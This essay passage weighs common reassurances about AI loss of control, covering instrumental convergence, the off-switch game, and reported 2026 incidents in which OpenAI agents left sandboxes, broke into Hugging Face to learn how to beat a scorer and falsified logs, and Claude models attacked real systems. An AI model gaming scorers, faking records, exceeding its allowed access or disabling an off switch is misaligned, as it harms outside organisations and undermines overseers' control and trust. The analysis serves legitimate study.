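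The example is simpler than any real firm. Demand would probably differ between rows, since prices would fall further as AI took over more tasks. People may also have to check the machine's work. If checking each of the nine tasks takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, every unit still needs 19 per cent of the original labour, and the firm needs about six workers instead of three. The need for checking therefore preserves some jobs, but only while the machine remains unreliable. Whether the dismissed workers find other employment depends on what else people will pay for, and on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone even when a machine could do the work better.

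Kelly's comparison with industry leads to the same conclusion. He is right that no machine has ever beaten an average person at everything, but the power loom ruined the hand weavers even though it could only weave. In the same essay where he calls superhuman AI a myth, Kelly predicts that AI will have remade everything in our lives by the end of the century.

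## "It is only a tool, and we can switch it off"

A person can accept that machines may become very capable and still expect people to stay in charge of them. The idea of an off switch for thinking machines is older than the name "artificial intelligence". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio lecture in which Turing imagined people keeping such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But he said that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

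Yampolskiy quotes the 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which was sceptical about large-scale loss of control. The panel also doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, but it still supported more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. It had no systems like today's to observe, so its doubts are evidence of what informed people expected in 2009 but little evidence of what AI agents do now.

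People who offer this reassurance today usually mean that AI has no goals of its own, that we can always switch it off, that testing will catch any faults before release, or that firms have every reason to build safe products. Any one of these claims might be enough if it were always true, so each needs its own answer.

### "AI has no goals of its own"

On this view, a computer program no more plans than a hammer does. A system will resist control only if it has an aim that control would frustrate. AI has only the aims that people give it, and nobody would give it the aim of staying switched on, so it will not resist.

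Instrumental convergence, the thesis behind the third step of Russell's argument, is an attempt to show that this conclusion does not follow, even if people only ever give AI harmless aims. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate final goals, which are what an agent ultimately aims at, from instrumental goals, which have value only because they help to achieve a final goal. The reasoning then has five steps:

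1. People give a system a harmless final goal, and the system chooses its actions by how far they advance that goal.
2. Some things help with nearly every final goal. They include staying in operation, having more resources, becoming better at reasoning, and keeping the goal itself unchanged.
3. It is a fact about the world that these things help, so a system that plans well enough will discover it.
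4. The system therefore pursues them, although nobody asked it to.
5. People who try to switch the system off or change its goal are now in its way, and it has a reason to stop them.

Russell's summary is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

The usual objection is that a machine would resist being switched off only if programmers built in a drive to survive or training produced one. People fear death because evolution favoured ancestors who avoided it, and machines have no such ancestors. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines that a clever machine will start to feel afraid, but the five steps don't require fear. A chess program has no feelings about its queen but protects it because losing the queen usually means losing the game.

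Grace has a better objection, to the first step. The argument works for a system that always takes whichever action best serves its goal. No real system does this, because finding the best possible action would take far too much computation. Real systems lie somewhere on a range that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also opens the windows, to a machine that would fund research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed reactions, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy for years without ever looking for a new way to do so, and nothing in it would lead it to disable an off switch.

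She also thinks customers may prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If strongly goal-directed systems tend to cause unwanted side effects, buyers have a reason to avoid them. How far ahead a goal extends matters too. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game would be foolish to spend that time raising money for better lessons.

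These are real reasons to doubt that every advanced system will seek power, but Grace accepts that there is commercial pressure to build goal-directed systems, because a user can name an outcome and leave the planning to the machine. Bengio adds that somebody might give a machine the goal of preserving itself, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity. He also points out that engineers design how a modern system learns rather than directly designing how it behaves, and that what it learns is hard to inspect.

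The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence about where such drives come from. Each agent had been given a computer security exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some stopped reasoning about their own exercise and began to collect access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. Nobody had asked for this, and it looks much like the pursuit of resources in step 2. OpenAI also found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. So the objectors may be right that drives have to be trained in, but this is less reassuring when a company can do it by accident.

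Self-preservation did not appear in the form many people would expect from the thesis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that some agents took part in experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. In the five steps, staying in operation is only a means to an end, so an agent that serves a wider purpose may give it up. But this also means that we can't use the thesis to predict which sub-goals a particular system will have.

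The "only a tool" response is even weaker on jobs, because software can replace a payroll department without having goals of its own. An employer can switch the software off but will seldom want to if it costs less than the staff did.

### "We can always switch it off"

This is mostly true of present systems, since they run on computers that companies own. But a switch helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong, that person is willing and allowed to press it, and the system has not made the switch useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the last of these conditions with a small mathematical model called the off-switch game.

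In the game, a robot considering an action that will affect a person has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's designers have given it the goal of doing what is best for the person, but it isn't sure how good or bad the action would be for her.

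Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The expected values are:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting for a person who blocks only bad actions:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting because the person knows something it does not. If she presses the switch, that is evidence that the action was bad, so a robot that aims to do what is best for her loses nothing. The paper proves that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

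The result depends on the link between the switch and the person's interests. If lightning cut the power half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Waiting for a person who never makes a mistake is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by it. If the person blocks one good action in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot has a reason to disable the switch even though its only goal is to help her. Designers have traditionally given AI systems a fixed objective that the systems treat as certain, which puts them in the same position as this robot.

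Most cases lie between these two. Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good, and *e* the chance that the person makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*. The last column of the table gives the highest *e* at which waiting is at least as good as the alternatives.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
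|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is unsure about its plan will defer to a person who is wrong two times in five, but one that is 99 per cent sure will override anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty, and few people judge complicated plans that well.

A robot would sometimes be right to override an attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But a machine that rated adult judgement as poorly as we rate a toddler's would override adults for the same reason, whether or not its rating was correct.

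Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible about what a person wants, because it then couldn't pick out actions worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, making the robot less sure than the evidence warranted made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A firm that wants its product to let people switch it off may therefore have to sell a less useful product.

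Later work has refined the analysis. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that the original paper treats the person as an irrational player and calculates the robot's best choice only under unrealistic statistical assumptions. This objection applies only to the part about people who make mistakes, because the proof for a person who always chooses correctly does not need those assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that has to learn what people want from what they tell it. If people's reasoning is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

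The game's largest assumption is that the robot's goal is the person's good, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a powerful system has that goal. The game also covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The game therefore gives a sound reason to think that people could build a machine that accepts being switched off, but no reason to think that they already have.

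A broader argument is that people would have many chances to step in before it came to the switch. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument and reconstruct it from remarks in the popular press. Its first premise is that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints:

- People build it.
- People give up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and computer chips.
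- The economy becomes fully automated.
- Somebody gives it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- People fail to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

The argument also requires that people can intervene at each checkpoint and so prevent the disaster. Pinker focuses on the first checkpoint, and his advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, relied on the last checkpoint when he asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of people misusing it.

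Swoboda and colleagues find the four later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could acquire money, influence and access without anyone granting them. It could also foresee a shutdown attempt and prepare by copying itself elsewhere or by becoming so entangled with power grids and banks that a shutdown would hurt everyone. They think the first checkpoint is more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and agree not to build it. Abilities sometimes appear in new models without warning, and competing companies have reasons to play down the danger. An open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory joined.

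Their case against the later checkpoints is strong for a fully formed superintelligence, but much of that strength comes from defining superintelligence as better than us at everything relevant, which includes outwitting the person at the switch. Earlier systems will be less capable, and people may be able to catch and correct them. Whether they do so in time depends on how fast AI improves and whether they use the chances they get.

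The argument also offers less comfort than people take from it. It concludes that people *can* prevent the disaster, but they would still have to watch for the danger and act on it. As Swoboda and colleagues observe, many of those who give the warnings agree that people can prevent it, and the open letter was itself an attempt to use a checkpoint.

People may also become less willing to switch AI off, even if it doesn't resist. A hospital that runs its appointments with AI can go back to its clerks in the first year. Ten years later, the clerks have gone and nobody remembers the old procedure. If AI takes over a lot of work, each shutdown will cause more disruption, and people will want stronger proof of danger before they agree to one.

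### "Testing will catch faults before release"

Companies test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them, and AI companies test their models too. Testing can prevent loss of control only if dangerous behaviour appears during the tests, somebody notices it, and the developer acts on it. The argument also relies on the unstated, seemingly obvious assumption that a system cannot do any harm while it is still being tested.

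In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that this last assumption had failed. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), in many cases without access to the internet or each other. By OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on 12 May, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service. But the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI resumed its security tests.

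By 8 July the agents were in contact again. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own networks. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. It says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

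The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but expected an automated scorer to reject them as cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says its scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

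Bengio's argument about loopholes applies here. Suppose people give a system a goal and a safety rule in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to reach within the rule, there is no problem. If it is hard, the system is under pressure to find a reading of the rule that permits what the rule was meant to prevent, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to raise profits within the letter of the law. That pressure is greatest when the exercise is impossible.

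Anthropic began to look for similar cases two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, because Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environments had misunderstood each other, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out of anything.

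Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised that it had entered a real company's systems and carried on. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before a public registry removed it about an hour later.
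- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values. That fairly describes how the models got onto the internet, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic does say that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what it believed about its surroundings. The company also warns against reading too much into the newest model's better conduct, since three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

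These events could count against the reassurance or in its favour. The case against it is that two leading developers wrongly believed their test environments were sealed, and outsiders suffered the consequences before anyone had decided whether to release anything. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack, so a rule about testing before release would not have covered the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

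On the second reading, the tests uncovered dangerous behaviour, people found out, and they were able to stop the systems. The tests also deliberately left out protections that the companies' products have. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. It also says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That system did not run on these tests. OpenAI had studied the incident closely before making this estimate, so its monitors might not do as well against something new.

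The second reading is right about the switch, but it gives too much credit to the people who had to decide to use it. OpenAI began to stop the tests 68 days after the first unauthorised message. Anthropic found its earliest cases about three months after they happened, and only because another company's accident prompted it to look. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

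It is also only partly true that people stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity there fell sharply from 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert, because many of the runs had ended and the agents were not finding what they were looking for. Hugging Face was also defending itself. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that it had already cancelled the passwords involved when OpenAI asked it to. OpenAI's shutdown therefore came too late to do much for Hugging Face, though it interrupted the agents inside OpenAI's own network.

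It also helped that the agents made little effort to hide from people. Many of them looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small false entries. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. The agents also made no apparent attempt to disguise their written reasoning, so investigators could later read what they had done. A system trying to escape human control would have a reason to disguise it.

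Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in, even though agents often recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A developer that relies on its models to restrain themselves would need a much larger share of them to refuse.

Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, took no payment from OpenAI and saw over a thousand transcripts. But they spent only six days on its premises, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit excluded its safeguards and its plans for repair. Nobody independent has yet confirmed that those repairs are adequate. One of the investigators, writing in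 a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get.

The Mythos 5 case shows another limit to testing. The model went ahead because it had concluded that its surroundings were simulated. Testing such a model shows how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and it might be more or less careful when it believes the consequences are real. A realistic test gives better information, but if containment fails during a hacking exercise, the model can break into real computers.

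### "Firms have every reason to build safe products"

The argument is that customers will avoid AI they can't control, just as they would avoid a car that drives off by itself, so companies will build safe products to avoid losing money. Firms do sometimes act this way. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which its chief executive called unacceptable. After the incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI held back some of its own training, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble. The companies made these decisions without a court order, even though they cost money.

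The incentive is strongest when the person harmed is the customer. Bengio's main objection is that much of the risk from AI is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. He compares it to the climate damage from fossil fuels. Grace makes a related point, though her argument is more optimistic. She says buyers' dislike of side effects will restrain firms somewhat, but firms will still build more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some side effects harm people other than the buyers.

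The 2026 incidents fit this pattern. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents broke in, and the three organisations in Anthropic's report had no part in its tests. Both companies had put their fullest protections on their customer products and left them off the tests. This was legitimate, since a test is meant to measure what a model can do without those protections. But it meant that the activity in which outsiders had the least say had the weakest safeguards.

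A firm can also misjudge the danger. Bengio notes that when future risks are very uncertain, developers easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. One of his examples of companies whose own interests did not stop them from doing harm is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Competition makes such misjudgements more tempting, since a company that waits for better evidence may lose its lead to a rival that goes ahead. A safe product does not protect jobs either, since a reliable machine needs fewer people to check its work.

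Some people accept all these criticisms of companies and draw a hopeful conclusion from them. If the danger comes from careless developers, gullible users and weak regulators, then we should deal with those, and we don't need to spend much time on machines that seize power. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty and set it out in five premises:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where there is some human frailty, such as ignorance, recklessness or malice.
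2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. It follows that people can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. We have good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

They think the argument is right about something important, since better-run companies and better-informed regulators would prevent many serious harms. They mainly doubt the fifth premise. People can't know which human failings could lead to catastrophe unless somebody studies how the catastrophe might happen. The argument also gives no reason why people can't do both kinds of work.

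The first premise has a different weakness. Several research groups might each publish a result that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the others. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination was a human frailty. But if every failure of foresight counts, every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the premise no longer helps us decide what to do about any of them.

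The incidents of 2026 partly support the argument. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner was an ordinary human mistake, and so was OpenAI's failure to pass on what one of its teams had seen in May. Good management would have helped with both. But OpenAI's staff needed to have thought about what software agents might do together to recognize a few messages between agents as a serious warning, and under the fifth premise they should neglect that kind of scenario.

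Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, is deeply worried about losing control of AI, while LeCun is not. At least one leading expert is therefore fundamentally wrong about the danger. With most technologies, people settle such disagreements by trying things and correcting what goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic could still apologize and make corrections in 2026 because Hugging Face and the other victims had survived. Swoboda and colleagues warn that humanity would probably not get a second attempt if a superintelligent system escaped control.

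## "Past technologies turned out well"

Humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far, including several that it handled badly. When people hear that we might not get a second attempt with a superintelligent AI, many of them point to that record and ask why this invention should be the exception. Their argument is an induction, which means that it draws a conclusion about a new case from what happened in earlier ones:

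1. Earlier technologies made people afraid of some disaster.
2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. AI is another technology of that kind.
4. So the fear of AI is probably wrong as well.

People can use this argument without understanding AI, which is part of its appeal. Someone who has watched a hundred perpetual-motion machines fail can reject the next one without finding the faulty part. Similarly, someone who accepts the induction from past technologies can conclude that Russell's argument for loss of control must fail somewhere, without identifying the faulty step.

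### Lists of past panics

People who make this argument usually list earlier technologies that caused alarm. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will weaken people's memories. In the 1890s, critics of cycling warned of a disfiguring "bicycle face". The article grants that AI could be different, but calls the historical record nearly one-sided.

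PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026) lists larger fears, including overpopulation, the end of oil, a new ice age, acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer and the millennium bug. Its writer remembers a pastor telling the congregation to store food before 1 January 2000. He bought one can of green beans, and the worst thing that happened that night was having to clean up foil confetti. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* recalls that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, and says we got an age of obesity instead. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, quotes 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the monster might soon be in control.

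The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, collects predictions by people the public had reason to take seriously. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it.

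These fears differ enormously in scale. Most of Dossier's nine are about morals, memory, privacy or family life, and a doctor's mistake about cyclists' faces tells us very little about a warning of extinction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation during the Industrial Revolution, or in the later nineteenth century, when trains and electric light were changing daily life in the cities. The closest was the "coal question", the worry that coal would run out and industry would end, which interested intellectuals but not the public. The fear of technology destroying civilisation became popular only after 1918, when people had seen what machine guns and industrial supply could do.

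If Palladium is right, PJ Media is wrong to claim that people expected every new form of transport to end civilisation. Only a few fears would then be comparable, such as war with modern weapons, nuclear war, exhausted resources, overpopulation and a ruined climate. Palladium still argues that these form a pattern, because the ideas spread through society in similar ways. But it says each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the pattern.

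### Did the fears prove wrong?

Some past technologies did turn out well despite warnings about them. Bicycles, for example, did not disfigure their riders' faces, as some people had feared. Warnings about other things have also been wrong, and the ice age that some people expected in the 1970s has shown no sign of arriving.

The warning about the ozone layer was correct, and people prevented a disaster by acting on it. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning badly. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, manufacturers switched to substitutes, and the layer has begun to recover. Acid rain similarly declined after governments made power stations cut their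 sulphur emissions.

The millennium bug is harder to classify. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year, so we should expect few failures if their work succeeded. Sceptics answer that countries that did far less of this work also had few failures. The fault could have been real even if some of the spending was unnecessary.

The predictions about war were partly right. The Second World War did not wipe out European civilisation, but it killed tens of millions of people. Palladium credits writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities but says they overestimated what it would achieve. Those fears also prompted statesmen to act, and the great powers signed a treaty limiting warship construction. Mueller himself quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to".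 That is a reason for confidence in restraint, but people have no reason to restrain a technology unless they see a danger in it.

Morgenthau was wrong to say that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, but the fact that none happened doesn't show that the risk was small. If the chance of one during the Cold War had been 30 per cent, peace would still have been the most likely outcome. Mueller makes a version of this point against people who warn about AI. He says that those who now give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be able to claim, if we are still here, that they were 90 per cent right. He is correct that survival would hardly test their forecast, and for the same reason it hardly tested the more careful forecasts of nuclear war.

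A defender of the induction can accept all of this and reply that it doesn't matter why the disasters didn't happen. Perhaps people notice dangers and deal with them, and we can expect them to do so again. This argument is better than the original, but it no longer supports the advice to stop worrying, because worry was part of how people dealt with the danger.

How soon people acted also matters. Aviation became safe because investigators studied crashes and regulators ordered changes. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Within two years, workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning and some doctors had objected, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. In both cases people learned from harm that had already happened, which was possible because there were plenty of survivors. The ozone agreement is more encouraging, since governments acted on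 a theory and some early measurements before most of the harm arrived.

### Alexander's search for a valid form

In a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander tries to work out what people who use this argument could mean. Someone had recently argued to him that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be harmless, so AI will be harmless too. He says that, as it stands, this is no better than arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

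He then tries to repair the argument. The speaker might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or the speaker might mean that prophecies of the end of the world always fail. But many of the usual examples were warnings of mass death, not of the end of the world, and some warnings of mass death have come true.

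Alternatively, the example may be meant only to show that warnings *can* be wrong. Alexander noticed that he had once admired an argument of this form from his own side. Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong to call something impossible. This kind of argument refutes only people who are completely certain, and few people on either side are completely certain.

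The example might also remind listeners of many other panics that came to nothing. Alexander replies that they could equally remember dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. A fair survey would have to fill in all four boxes of the table below.

| | It did serious harm | It did little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people gave warning** | Ozone-depleting gases, bombing of cities | Bicycles, telegraphs |
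| **Too few people worried** | Cigarettes, leaded petrol | Zip fasteners |

The usual lists consist of things that people warned about and that turned out to be harmless. Dossier took its examples from an online timeline of moral panics, and people seldom call a fear a moral panic unless they think it was mistaken. To find out how well warnings predict harm, one would have to compare the share of harmful things among those people warned about with the share among those they didn't. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible in principle.

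Finally, he tries treating the example as one piece of evidence among many, like the quality of one army's tanks in a forecast of who will win a war. A case picked at random would count for a little, but one chosen to suit the argument counts for almost nothing, because everyone already knew that such cases exist. He adds that even the fear of coffee was not foolish. Kings suspected coffee houses of breeding revolution, and people who met in them did help to bring about the French Revolution.

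Alexander ends by admitting that he still doesn't know what people who make this argument are thinking, but he gives up a little early on his first attempt to repair it. It may be true that most technologies don't go wrong, and someone who knew nothing else about AI would be right to start from that record. The natural next question is how low a risk the record supports.

### What the record is worth in numbers

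The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases, known as the rule of succession. Suppose that each new technology has the same unknown chance *r* of causing a global catastrophe. Before looking at the record, Laplace would treat every value of *r* from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The chance that *n* technologies in a row cause no catastrophe is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is tiny if *r* is large, so a clean record makes the large values implausible. Averaging over the values according to how well they fit the record gives the chance of catastrophe from the next technology:

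∫ *r*(1 − *r*)ⁿ d*r* ÷ ∫ (1 − *r*)ⁿ d*r* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Fifty major technologies without a global catastrophe therefore give an average value for *r* of 1/52, or about 2 per cent. The true value could be higher, and the same calculation leaves a 5 per cent chance that it is above 5.7 per cent.

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron grants that this time may be different, "but we would bet against it". He would be right to bet that way if the chance of disaster were 2 per cent, or even 10 per cent, but nobody would board an aircraft with a one in 52 chance of crashing. So even if we accept every premise of the induction, fifty safe technologies are too few to show that the next one is safe enough to ignore.

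A defender can get a much lower figure by counting more technologies, and a critic can get a much higher one by counting fewer.

| What counts as an earlier case | Number of cases | Chance for the next case | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every notable invention | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Major technologies | 50 | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Technologies that transformed the whole economy | 10 | 8.3% | 24% |
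| Machines more capable than people | 0 | 50% | 95% |

The numbers of cases are illustrative, since no official list of technologies exists. The last row has no cases, so its even chance of AI destroying us comes entirely from the assumption Laplace started from and is not a finding about AI. That assumption, which statisticians call a prior, affects the other rows too. For fifty technologies, the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives about 1 per cent instead of 2.

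The result also depends on whether we count technologies or years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If we treat that as 80 safe years, the rule gives a 1/82 chance, about 1.2 per cent, that one will be used in the next year. For the next 80 years, the chance is 1 − 81/161, or about 50 per cent. Nobody should use these figures as a forecast, but they show that the long nuclear peace, which Mueller finds reassuring, does not by itself produce a reassuring number. They also show that a technology can count as safe in the table while it is still dangerous.

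Each row of the first column names a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. The best reason to keep AI out of the class of ordinary technologies is that it can act by itself. A printing press does nothing without an operator, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had asked them to. Fires and engineered microbes also spread without anyone's help, but they don't make plans. Every step of Russell's argument is about a machine that pursues an objective, and almost nothing on the lists of panics pursues one.

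However, every technology is new in some respect, so anyone determined to find a difference will find one. AI also has much in common with past technologies. Companies make it, it runs on equipment that somebody owns, and laws apply to those who sell it.

People who are unsure which class AI belongs to can divide their belief between the two, but their estimate of the risk will still be above 2 per cent. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that AI belongs with the fifty major technologies, and 10 per cent sure that it is in a class of its own with an even chance of disaster. The total risk is then 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 50, or 6.7 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 10 per cent of doubt. The even chance is an arbitrary figure, but the calculation shows that adding more harmless inventions to the list would hardly lower the total, and that lowering it further would take a reason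 to think that AI belongs on the list.

Laplace recognized that his rule leaves out what we know about how something works. He used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day in recorded history, but added that the chance is far greater for someone who understands what makes it rise. Such knowledge should usually count for more than a tally of past outcomes, and with AI it could raise or lower the estimated chance that the technology turns out well.

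### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Another reason to distrust a clean record is that if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that leave few or no survivors. The paper mainly discusses natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but the same reasoning applies to disasters caused by technology.

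Suppose civilisations on 100 planets each face a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that only one in ten of those struck would survive. On average, 50 civilisations escape the disaster and 5 of the other 50 survive it. Only 5 of the 55 remaining civilisations, or 9 per cent, have the disaster in their records, so historians who pooled their records would estimate the risk at 9 per cent instead of 50. In general, if the disaster has probability *P* and a civilisation struck by it survives with probability *Q*, the share of surviving civilisations with the disaster in their history is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).

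Critics reply that the survivors have overlooked their own survival as evidence. If another 100 planets each had only a 1 per cent chance of the disaster, 99 of them would have living historians and a clean record, compared with 50 of the dangerous planets in the first group. A historian who doesn't know which group she lives in should therefore take her clean record as evidence, by about two to one, that her planet is one of the safer ones.

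Following the 2010 paper's reasoning means counting only the planets that still have historians. Of these, 99.9 per cent of the safer ones and 91 per cent of the dangerous ones have a clean record, so a clean record is only 1.1 times as likely on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. If nobody ever survived the disaster, every planet with historians would have a clean record, so the record would be no evidence of safety.

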